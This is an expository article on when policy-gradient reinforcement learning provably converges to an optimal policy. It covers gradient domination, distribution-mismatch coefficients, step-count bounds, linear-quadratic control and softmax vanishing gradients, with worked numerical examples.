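# When policy-gradient training provably reaches an optimal policy, and whether large networks meet the conditions

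## Policies, rewards and what a convergence guarantee says

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does. The system follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or, for a language model, of each response to a prompt. The policy has adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. A policy-gradient method estimates how the expected reward would change if each parameter changed slightly, adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that increases it, and repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists physical robots, network simulators and reward models built from human preferences among the settings that suit these methods.

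A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward. Much of the theory about AI systems studies optimal policies because they are easier to reason about than trained networks. Incentive theorems, for example, derive what an agent would do if its policy were optimal. But we can use a proof about the optimal policy to predict how a trained system behaves only if training brings the system near the optimum. Since 2018, researchers have worked out mathematically whether it does in a growing number of cases, though their results hold only under certain conditions.

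### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, and a distribution $\rho$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts as about 0.35, and the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

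Three functions describe how well a policy $\pi$ does. The value is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the policy's average behavior in state $s$.

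Training maximizes $V^{\pi}(\rho)$, the value averaged over starting states. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some single policy is best from every state, so an optimal policy need not do worse from one starting state to do better from another. Bhandari and Russo (2019) note in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that, in finite problems, a policy that maximizes the average is optimal from every state to which $\rho$ gives positive probability. It may do badly from other states.

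It also matters where a policy spends its time. The discounted state visitation distribution,

$$d^{\pi}_{\rho}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s),$$

gives the share of discounted time in each state. If an agent leaves its starting state at once for a second state and stays there, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Kakade and Langford used this distribution in 2002 to compare any two policies exactly:

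$$V^{\pi}(\rho) - V^{\pi'}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_{\rho}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big].$$

In words, the gain from switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ is the average, over the states $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there, of each action's advantage under $\pi'$. So a policy is optimal if no action in any state has a positive advantage under it.

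The bandit, named after the slot machine, is the smallest MDP. It has one state, and future rewards carry no weight ($\gamma = 0$). The agent pulls one of several arms, collects a reward and faces the same choice again. In a contextual bandit, a new state, called the context, arrives each round, and the action affects the reward but not the next context. Training a language model with a single score for each whole answer is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as context and the answer as action.

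### The gradient and how to estimate it

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved for any differentiable policy, gives the slope of the value in a form that one can estimate from experience:

$$\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\rho) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_\theta}_{\rho}(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\;g(s,a)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a).$$

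Here $g(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$. The theorem weights each direction by how well the action turns out.

Changing the policy also changes which states the agent reaches, yet the formula contains no derivative of the state distribution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows why with a short derivation for episodes of finite length. The probability of an episode is a product of policy terms and environment terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment terms do not contain $\theta$, so they vanish on differentiation. This leaves the sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ over the actions, times the episode's total reward, so a learner can follow the gradient without a model of the environment. An action cannot influence earlier rewards, so each term needs only the rewards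 from its own step onward.

The policy-gradient formula weights states by how often the current policy visits them, but the shortfall from an optimal policy depends on the states that the optimal policy visits, by Kakade and Langford's identity. A policy that rarely reaches those states receives little gradient from them.

REINFORCE, the algorithm that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, turns the formula into a procedure. In its episodic form:

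1. Run the current policy for several complete episodes and record every state, action and reward.
2. Work backwards through each episode to find the return at each step, meaning the discounted reward from that step to the end.
3. Multiply $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ by the return at step $t$ (and, in a discounted problem, by $\gamma^t$), and add up over the episode.
4. Average over episodes, move $\theta$ a short step along the result, and collect new episodes with the new policy.

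The return serves as an estimate of the unknown $Q$. It is unbiased, because its average over many episodes equals $Q$, but noisy, because a single return depends on every later random event in the episode. A standard way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the state but not on the action. The action probabilities in a state sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0 and the baseline drops out of the expected update, as *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (2022) explains. With $V^{\pi}(s)$ as the baseline, each action is weighted by its advantage.

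Actor-critic methods replace the raw return with a learned estimate. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, call the policy the actor and the value estimate the critic. After each action, the critic moves its estimate for the current state and action toward the reward just received plus its estimate for the next state and action. The actor then takes a gradient step using the critic's estimate in place of $Q$. The critic accumulates experience from past episodes, which reduces the noise but introduces bias, so the actor moves in the wrong direction if the critic is wrong. Konda and Tsitsiklis control the bias by letting the critic learn on a faster time scale than the actor and by deriving the critic's features from the form of the policy.

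### One gradient by hand

For example, a bandit might have two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. A softmax policy has a real-valued score, or logit, for each arm, and pulls each arm with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. If the logits are 0 for the first arm and $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ for the second, the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, so the expected reward is 0.25.

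*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivative of a softmax bandit's expected reward with respect to the logit of arm $a$ as $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the current expected reward. For the arm with reward 1, this is $0.25 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.1875$, and for the arm with reward 0, it is $0.75 \times (0 - 0.25) = -0.1875$. A step of size 0.4 moves the logits from 0 and about 1.10 to 0.075 and about 1.02. This raises the probability of choosing the arm with reward 1, which equals the expected reward, from 0.25 to about 0.279.

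REINFORCE estimates the same gradient by sampling arms. With probability 0.25 it pulls the arm with reward 1, and its gradient estimate for that arm's logit is $1 \times (1 - 0.25) = 0.75$. With probability 0.75 it pulls the arm with reward 0, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$, which is the exact gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25 from the reward changes the two possible estimates to 0.5625 and 0.0625. Their average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from about 0.105 to 0.047.

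If $p$ is the probability of choosing the rewarded arm, the gradient for that arm's logit is $p(1-p)$. The gradient is about 0.001 whether $p$ is 0.999 or 0.001, so a gradient near zero can occur with an almost perfect policy or an almost worthless one.

### What "convergence" can mean

Theorems that share the phrase "global convergence" can support quite different predictions, and most results from before 2018 did not establish global convergence. Agarwal and colleagues use the term "folklore guarantee" for convergence to a stationary point, a parameter setting at which the gradient is zero, provided that the objective is smooth and the gradients are exact or unbiased. Konda and Tsitsiklis wrote that one cannot expect to prove that a gradient-based method converges to a globally optimal policy. Sutton and colleagues claim convergence to "a locally optimal policy" in their abstract, but their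 theorem shows only that the gradient tends to zero. This does not establish even local optimality, because a point with zero gradient may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point, as *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) points out.

An example from Bhandari and Russo shows how bad a stopping point can be. There are two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. When $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2, the best plan is to go right and stay there. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of choosing right, which is the same in both states, so $\theta = 1$ is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start on the left, the expected cost is $10 + 19\theta - 27\theta^2$. This is 10 at $\theta = 0$, peaks at more than 13 near $\theta = 0.35$, and falls to 2 at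 $\theta = 1$. Gradient descent that starts with $\theta$ below the peak moves to $\theta = 0$ and stays there, because no small permitted change lowers the cost. A slight increase in $\theta$ adds occasional moves to the right, each followed almost at once by a move back, and every move costs 2.

Positive results were rare until the end of the 2010s. Bhandari and Russo mention a 2008 proof by Kunnumkal and Topaloglu for setting inventory levels. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), by Fazel and colleagues, proved global convergence for a classic control problem with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The two 2019 papers, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Bhandari and Russo, then gave conditions for broad classes of MDPs. They relied largely on gradient domination, an inequality under which a small gradient implies a small shortfall from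 the optimum.

An asymptotic theorem proves that the policy approaches the optimum in the limit of infinitely many steps, but it doesn't bound how many steps are needed to get close. For example, if the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ steps were $1/\ln t$, it would tend to zero, but reducing it to 0.01 would take $e^{100}$ steps, more than $10^{43}$. A finite-time theorem gives a number of steps that suffices for an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected reward is within ε of the optimal policy's. This bound is informative only if its constants are of reasonable size, and some of them depend on the number of states or the starting policy.

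Bounds also differ in which policy they cover. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, give one theorem about the smallest shortfall among all policies up to step $T$ and another about the shortfall of policy $T$ itself. With exact gradients and small enough steps, the difference doesn't matter, because every step raises the expected reward and the last policy is therefore the best. With noisy steps, the last policy may not be the best, and finding the best among thousands takes further evaluation. Other results, including several reviewed in *Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient with Hessian-aided Momentum Variance Reduction* (2024), bound the average shortfall over the whole run. In a bandit whose best arm gives a reward of 1, the average shortfall over 1,000 policies can be 0.01 even if ten of them, including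 the last, earn nothing.

Exact gradients are an idealization, because computing one requires the transition probabilities and rewards for every state and action, which nobody has when training a large network. Cen and Chi assume exact gradients throughout to isolate the optimization problem, and many of the cleanest theorems also rely on them. Estimating gradients from samples requires data, so researchers count samples separately from steps. Sampling can also change where training ends. Williams described a two-action learning rule that always moves toward the better action in expectation but has a positive probability of settling permanently on the worse one. He compared it to a biased random walk between two absorbing barriers. In the bandit worked out by hand, the empty arm gives no reward, so pulling it never raises its probability. If it gave a reward of 0.5 and the learner used no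 baseline, every pull would raise its probability.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on which policies it is compared with. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish complete policy classes, which can represent every policy, from restricted ones, such as neural networks of a fixed size. With a restricted class, the most one can hope for in general is to match the best policy in the class, which may be much worse than the best policy overall. Suppose two contexts arrive equally often, only one arm gives a reward of 1 in each, that arm differs between the contexts, and the policy cannot tell them apart. The best policy in the class then averages 0.5 per round, while the best policy overall averages 1. Training that converges to 0.5 still counts as converging "globally" within its class.

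| Aspect of the claim | Weaker form | Stronger form |
|---|---|---|
| Where training ends | A stationary point | The global optimum |
| When it gets there | In the limit | Within a stated number of steps |
| Which policy the bound covers | The best one found, or the average over the run | The last one |
| What the learner can compute | Exact gradients only | Gradients estimated from samples |
| What the policy is compared with | The best policy in its class | The best of all policies |

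## When a vanishing gradient means an optimal policy

A function is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. Such a graph lies on or below each of its tangents, so where the gradient is zero, the tangent is flat and no other point is higher. Expected reward is not concave, even in very small problems.

Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if it gets both right. If $p$ and $q$ are its probabilities of choosing correctly, the expected undiscounted reward is $pq$. This is 1/16 when both probabilities are 1/4, and 9/16 when both are 3/4. A concave function would be at least the average of these values, 5/16, at the midpoint, but $pq$ is only 1/4 there, so it is not concave. Agarwal and colleagues use a small deterministic MDP to prove that expected reward can be non-concave both in the logits of a softmax policy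 and under the direct parameterization, in which the parameters are the action probabilities. Mei and colleagues show that with softmax, this can happen even with a single state.

The two-choice problem also has a bad stationary point. The derivative of $pq$ is $q$ with respect to $p$ and $p$ with respect to $q$, so both are zero at $p = q = 0$, where the agent earns nothing. They are zero because correcting one choice doesn't help while the other is always wrong. If half the training episodes instead begin at the second choice, as if the agent had already made the first one correctly, the objective becomes $\tfrac12 pq + \tfrac12 q$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ at the same point is 1/2, so the point is no longer stationary, although the task is the same. Gradient ascent raises $q$, and once $q$ is positive it raises $p$ as well.

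### Deriving gradient domination

Kakade and Langford's identity, known as the performance difference lemma, turns this observation into a general inequality. In the proof, an agent follows $\pi$ and at each step $t$ records $\gamma^t\left(r_t + \gamma V^{\pi'}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi'}(s_t)\right)$. When these records are summed over the whole run, the value terms cancel in pairs, leaving the discounted reward earned under $\pi$ minus $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$. Given $s_t$ and $a_t$, the expected value of the term in parentheses is the advantage $A^{\pi'}(s_t,a_t)$. The difference in value between the two policies is therefore an expected discounted sum of advantages.

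Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the start distribution used for training, $\mu$, from the one used to evaluate the policy, $\rho$. Under the direct parameterization, the derivative of the training objective $V^{\pi}(\mu)$ with respect to the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)/(1-\gamma)$. This is the action's value, weighted by how often the policy visits the state.

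The derivation has five steps.

1. Apply the lemma to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the current policy $\pi$:
$$V^{*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a|s)A^{\pi}(s,a).$$
2. In each state, replace the average advantage of the optimal policy's actions with the largest advantage of any action, $\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)$. The right-hand side can only grow.
3. Multiply and divide each term by $d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)$, and move the largest ratio $d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)/d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)$ in front of the sum. This is legitimate because the largest advantage in a state is never negative: a policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero.
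4. The remaining sum, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)$, equals $\max_{\bar\pi}(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\mu)$. The maximizing $\bar\pi$ puts all its probability on the best action in each state. We may exchange $A$ for $Q$ here because the probabilities of both policies sum to 1.
5. Training episodes begin in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, and the first step carries weight $1-\gamma$, so $d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)\ge(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ whatever the policy does later.

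Together these steps give gradient domination:

$$V^{*}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\mu).$$

The last factor is the largest gain from any permitted change of policy, as estimated from the gradient. The middle factor, the distribution mismatch coefficient, compares how often an optimal policy visits each state with how often training starts there. If the last factor is zero and the middle factor is finite, the shortfall is zero.

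In the two-choice problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always chooses wrongly falls 0.9 short of the optimal return when it starts at the first choice, because an optimal policy would receive the reward one step later. An optimal policy spends 0.1 and 0.09 of its discounted time at the first and second choices. If half the episodes start at each, the larger ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The end state does not matter because no action there has any effect. The predicted gain is 0.5, so the inequality limits the shortfall to at most 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, close to the true 0.9. If every episode starts at the first choice, the ratio for the second is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

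### The number of steps

Projected gradient ascent is the simplest algorithm to which the inequality applies. It adds a multiple of the gradient to the table of action probabilities, then replaces each state's entries with the nearest valid distribution. For example, if the probabilities in a state are 0.9 and 0.1 and the step adds 0.3 to the first, they become 1.2 and 0.1, which the projection replaces with the nearest valid pair, 1 and 0.

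With a small enough step size, each step raises the objective by an amount that depends on the size of the gradient. The objective cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the gradient must become small at some point, and gradient domination then implies a small shortfall. Writing $D$ for the mismatch coefficient, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the best policy found in $T$ steps is ε-optimal whenever

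$$T > \frac{64\,\gamma\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\,\epsilon^2}\,D^2,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The step size is $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$.

For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.99, values range up to 100. To come within 1 of the optimum, the theorem requires about $2.5\times10^{16}D^2$ steps. The coefficient $D$, taken over all states, is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1. At a billion steps per second, training would take about 290 days if $D = 1$. If training starts uniformly from all 100 states, $D$ can be as large as 100, and the time could reach about 8,000 years.

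These step counts are sufficient, and an actual run may need far fewer. Cen and Chi report that Xiao improved the bound in 2022 to the order of $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|D^2/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon)$. Apart from constants, this is a hundredfold reduction in the example, but the bound still grows with the fifth power of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the square of the mismatch coefficient. The theorem therefore proves that the method converges to an optimal policy, but its step count is of little use for predicting how much progress a run of realistic length will make. Softmax policies need a separate analysis, because their gradients also shrink as the policy becomes nearly deterministic.

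### Policy classes that are closed under improvement

A table with an entry for every state and action is impossible for most problems of interest. Bhandari and Russo looked for conditions that would also cover restricted classes of policies, and derived them from policy iteration, a classical method for solving MDPs. Policy iteration first computes the value of the current policy. Then, in each state, it switches to the action that would be best if the current policy were followed from the next step on. This second stage is a one-step problem, usually much simpler than the original.

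The first condition is that the policy class is closed under policy improvement. For every policy in the class, the class must also contain one that chooses the best action in each state, assuming the original policy is followed afterward. The second condition applies to the cost of following a new policy for one step and the current policy afterward, averaged over states in proportion to how often the current policy visits them. As a function of the new policy's parameters, this average must have no stationary points other than its optima. Under some smoothness assumptions, and with a start distribution that covers every state an optimal policy visits, the two conditions imply that every stationary point of the full problem is optimal.

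The proof uses the fact that, at the current policy, the gradient of the long-run cost equals the gradient of the average one-step cost, up to scaling. If the long-run gradient is zero, the one-step gradient is zero too. The second condition then implies that no policy in the class improves on the current one in the one-step problem, and closure implies that no policy outside the class does either. So no one-step switch helps in any state that the current policy visits, and these states include every state from which training starts. A policy that no one-step switch can improve in any of these states is optimal in them.

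The left-right example from the same paper fails the first condition. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of choosing right in both states. At $\theta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the long-run cost is 10 from the left state and 11 from the right. From the left, staying and then following the policy costs 10, while moving right has an immediate cost of 2 and a total cost of 2 + 0.9 × 11 = 11.9. From the right, staying once and then following the policy costs 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, less than 11. The best one-step switch therefore chooses left in the left state and right in the right state. No single value of $\theta$ can represent this, even though the class contains the optimal policy, $\theta = 1$.

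Closure is stronger than containing an optimal policy but weaker than containing all policies. For example, classes of threshold rules are closed in certain stopping problems, where the agent must decide when to accept an offer. If a class is only approximately closed, Bhandari and Russo bound how far any stationary point can fall short of optimal in terms of the error in closure. They also show that containing an optimal policy is enough if the problem has a fixed number of stages, the policy has separate parameters for each stage, and training can start an episode at any stage.

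The convergence-rate results also rely on gradient domination of the one-step problem. Gradient domination then holds for the long-run problem too, with a constant that depends on how well one-step errors, measured under the start distribution, indicate the distance from the optimum. Coverage matters here too, because a poor start distribution makes this constant large or infinite.

### Linear-quadratic control

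The best-known restricted class that meets the conditions comes from linear-quadratic control. There, the state $x$ and the action $u$ are vectors, the next state is $Ax + Bu$, and the cost of a step is the quadratic function $x^{\top}Qx + u^{\top}Ru$. An optimal policy has the form $u = -Kx$ for some matrix $K$, so the search can be restricted to such matrices.

In one dimension we can do everything by hand. Let the next state be $x + u$, the cost $x^2 + u^2$, and the starting state 1 or −1. Under $u = -kx$, the total cost without discounting is

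$$C(k) = \frac{1+k^2}{2k-k^2}\quad\text{for } 0<k<2,$$

and infinite otherwise. The minimum is about 1.618, at $k \approx 0.618$. At $k = 1$ the cost is 2 from either starting state, and $2x^2$ from a general state $x$. The one-step problem is then to choose $u$ to minimize $x^2 + u^2 + 2(x+u)^2$. This is a convex quadratic in $u$, and its solution is $u = -\tfrac23 x$, which is again a linear policy. Both conditions hold, and one round of policy iteration has reduced the cost from 2 to 1.625.

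In higher dimensions the full problem is non-convex. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* gives an example in which two matrices have finite cost but the matrix halfway between them has infinite cost. The paper still proves that the shortfall is at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient. Because the gradient is squared in this bound, a suitable step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining shortfall, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. For ordinary gradient descent, this logarithm is multiplied by a factor that is polynomial in the size of the problem's matrices and the starting cost.

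The step count is smallest for the Gauss-Newton method, which rescales the gradient and is the same as policy iteration at full step size. In the one-dimensional example, the theorem guarantees that each full-size step removes about 85% of the shortfall. Starting from $k = 1$, 16 steps are enough to bring the shortfall below one millionth.

Fazel and colleagues prove this under two assumptions. The initial policy must have finite cost, which in the example means a $k$ between 0 and 2. The starting states must also vary in every direction of the state space. If a system has two independent components and the second always starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the parameters that control it receive no gradient. Random disturbances during the run can supply the variation instead.

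### The chain and its flat region

The left-right problem shows why coverage is a separate requirement. The policy has two parameters, one for each state, so the class contains every policy and is closed under improvement. If every episode starts on the left, a policy that always goes left never visits the right state, and the parameter for that state has zero gradient. Moving right from the left state appears worse, with a cost of 11.9 compared with 10 for going left. Under the direct parameterization, this policy is therefore a stationary point with a cost of 10, whereas the optimum costs 2. If some episodes start on the right, the policy learns to stay there, and once the probability of staying exceeds about 0.70, moving right from the left state becomes worthwhile.

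Occasional visits to the important states are not enough to remove the difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues demonstrate this with a chain of $H+2$ states and four actions. One action moves the agent toward the far end, and the other three lead back. The only reward is 1 per step for taking the forward action in the last state. The agent starts at the near end, and the discount factor is $H/(H+1)$, so that rewards at the far end still matter. They consider any policy that gives every action a positive probability but chooses the forward action with a probability below 1/4 in every state. For such a policy they prove

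$$\|\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\|\le (1/3)^{H/4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_\theta}(s_0)\ge \frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^H}.$$

At $H = 100$, the first formula gives about $10^{-12}$ and the second about 12.6. The gradient bound is stated only for $H$ of about 562 or more, where the first formula gives less than $10^{-67}$ and the second more than 70. But a direct estimate shows that the gradient at $H = 100$ is even smaller than $10^{-12}$. The derivative for a state is the expected discounted number of visits to it, times the value of an action there. An agent that steps back at least three times as often as it steps forward has a chance of at most about 1/3 of ever getting one state further along, except close to the start, where it cannot fall back far. To reach a given state and then the reward, it must make about 100 such advances, which contribute a factor of about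 $3^{-100}$, or $2\times10^{-48}$. The gradient is therefore below $10^{-40}$, even with generous allowances for repeated visits and the size of the reward.

A gradient this small has no practical effect, even if it is computed exactly. With the step size of the projected-gradient theorem, a gradient of $10^{-12}$ would change a probability by about $10^{-19}$. In double-precision arithmetic, adding a change that small to a number near 0.2 leaves the number the same after rounding. A learner that estimates the gradient from episodes will almost certainly see no reward, so its estimate will be exactly zero.

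Some optimization methods escape saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but the surface curves upward in some direction, by using second derivatives or random perturbations to find that direction. They don't help much here because the curvature is tiny too. The bound of Agarwal and colleagues covers all derivatives up to order $H/(40\ln 2H)-1$. For $H = 1{,}000$ this includes the first and second derivatives, and for $H = 10{,}000$ it includes the first 24. This nearly flat region contains a substantial share of all policies.

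The chain is still easy for other algorithms. E³, by Kearns and Singh, and R-MAX, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, keep track of which actions they have tried in which states and seek out the unfamiliar ones. The number of samples they need is polynomial in the size of the problem. With $H = 100$ there are only 408 state-action pairs, and because the chain is deterministic, trying each pair once is enough to learn the whole chain. The difficulty is specific to methods that use a small gradient as evidence of a good policy, because in the chain the gradient is already small at a poor starting policy.

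### What restarting everywhere would require

Starting training episodes from every state of the chain fixes the vanishing-gradient problem. With uniform starts over the 102 states, the mismatch coefficient falls from infinity to about 37. Roughly one episode in a hundred begins in the last state, where the forward action earns the reward immediately. The agent can learn that action first, then the forward action in the state before it, and so on back to the start of the chain. The bound on the number of projected-gradient steps is now finite, but for $\epsilon = 1$ it is still about $4\times10^{19}$.

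Uniform starts are much less helpful in large problems. Chess has on the order of $10^{45}$ board layouts, according to *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough* (2026), which studies a different learning method that also relies on varied starts. Every real game begins from the same layout, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the opening position alone accounts for at least 1% of an optimal policy's discounted time. A uniform start distribution picks that position with probability $10^{-45}$, so the mismatch coefficient is at least $10^{43}$, and the bound contains its square.

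A better start distribution would concentrate on the states that an optimal policy visits, but Agarwal and colleagues observe that constructing one requires already knowing that policy. Recorded games by strong players, or demonstrations of a task, might supply a rough substitute. But the coefficient depends on the worst-covered state, so it can still be infinite if an otherwise good set of demonstrations misses one state on the optimal path.

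Many systems cannot be started from an arbitrary state. A simulator can load any saved state, but someone would have to set a physical robot's position and speed before each episode. A system that learns while in use has no restarts. *Curious Explorer* (2021) handles training in which every episode begins from the same state. Its algorithm trains a series of increasingly exploratory policies with a reward for reaching rarely visited states, then uses the states they reach as starting points for REINFORCE. The paper proves global convergence without assuming coverage in advance, but the method needs a separate exploration phase that ordinary policy-gradient training does not have.

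Another option is to learn from data that a different policy collected. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) proves convergence with no assumption on the start distribution, which, as the paper notes, the user usually does not control. The proof instead requires the data-collecting policy to explore sufficiently. This is useful if such a policy is available, but someone still has to ensure that the data include the important states.

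Coverage is easiest to achieve in a contextual bandit, where actions do not influence which context comes next. The distribution of contexts is then the same for every policy, and if training and evaluation both use that distribution, the mismatch coefficient is exactly 1. For a language model that receives one score per answer, training on representative prompts is therefore enough for coverage. The state distribution does not affect whether the model ever produces a good answer to those prompts.

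Changing the start distribution after training also weakens the guarantee. Cen and Chi note that the shortfall under the new distribution is at most the shortfall under the old one, multiplied by the largest ratio of any state's new start probability to its old one. If that largest ratio comes from a kind of situation that makes up 0.1% of starts in training and 10% in use, it is 100. A policy within 0.01 of the optimum in training could then fall short by as much as 1 in use.

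### Start distributions that omit states

For softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with exact gradients converges to an optimal policy if every state has a positive starting probability. They left open whether it still does so without this condition. They were concerned because the gradient for a state is proportional to how often the policy visits it, so rare visits act like a very small step size.

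Mei and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2020. Their counterexample consists of several separate bandits, in which each state leads only to itself whatever the agent does. If training never starts in one of these states, the parameters for that state never change, and gradient ascent can settle on a policy that is not optimal there. But that state is also unreachable from the others, so the policy still maximizes the reward on which it trains. The counterexample therefore rules out a guarantee of optimality from every state, but not a guarantee of optimality from the states where training starts. Mei and colleagues left the question open for unichain MDPs, in which, roughly, no policy splits the states into separate groups that the agent cannot leave.

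*Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives sufficient conditions for a policy that is optimal from some starting states to be optimal from all of them. The conditions depend on which states the agent can reach from which others. This result clarifies how good a policy that maximizes the training objective would be, but it does not prove that gradient ascent finds one.

*On the Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient under Hadamard Parameterization* (2023) still described convergence as an open question, and *Beyond Stationarity* (2023), which analyzes softmax training for problems with a fixed number of steps, kept the coverage assumption. The clearest progress is on problems where every policy eventually visits every state. For these, *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves convergence for a version of the update that weights states by undiscounted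 visits. The visit frequencies vary continuously with the policy and are always positive, so they cannot come arbitrarily close to zero. I have found no general answer for ordinary discounted softmax training in the harder case, where the frequency of visits to an important state can approach zero as training proceeds.

The left-right problem, with one parameter per state and every episode starting on the left, is a small example of this. Let $p$ be the probability of moving right from the left state and $q$ the probability of staying on the right. While $q$ is below about 0.70, training lowers $p$, so the agent visits the right state less often. Under the direct parameterization, $p$ can reach zero, and learning about the right state then stops. Under softmax, $p$ only approaches zero. As it does, the updates to both logits shrink in proportion to $p$: the left one's because a softmax gradient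 contains the action's probability, and the right one's because the agent reaches the right state with probability $p$. The left logit still falls without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and the right logit keeps rising as the left one falls. Eventually $q$ passes 0.70, moving right gives the higher return, and $p$ recovers.

Softmax training with exact gradients and small steps therefore reaches the optimum in this example, but how long it takes depends heavily on where it starts. If $p$ and $q$ both start at 0.1, $p$ falls to roughly $10^{-7}$ before it starts to rise. If $q$ starts at 0.01 instead, $p$ falls to around $10^{-80}$, and the recovery takes more than $10^{75}$ steps.

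## Softmax policy gradient with exact gradients

The left-right problem ended with a softmax policy that reaches the optimum but may need more than $10^{75}$ steps. A tabular softmax policy has a separate logit $\theta(s,a)$ for every state and action. The logits can take any real values, so gradient ascent needs no projection back to valid probabilities. The derivative of the training objective with respect to $\theta(s,a)$ is

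$$\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}_{\mu}(s)\,A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\;\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

The last factor, the action's own probability, is absent from the gradient under the direct parameterization, and it breaks the gradient-domination argument. A vanishing gradient meant that no action had a positive advantage under the direct parameterization, but under softmax it can also mean that the policy almost never takes the good action. For example, in the same state, an action with an advantage of 10 and a probability of $10^{-8}$ has a derivative a hundred times smaller than one with an advantage of 0.001 and a probability of 0.01.

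The gradient is therefore close to zero at every nearly deterministic policy, whichever actions the policy favors. If one action is strictly best, no finite logits give the optimal policy, so the logits have to grow without limit to converge to it. With two actions, a logit gap of 4.6 gives the better one a probability of 99%, and a gap of 9.2 gives 99.99%.

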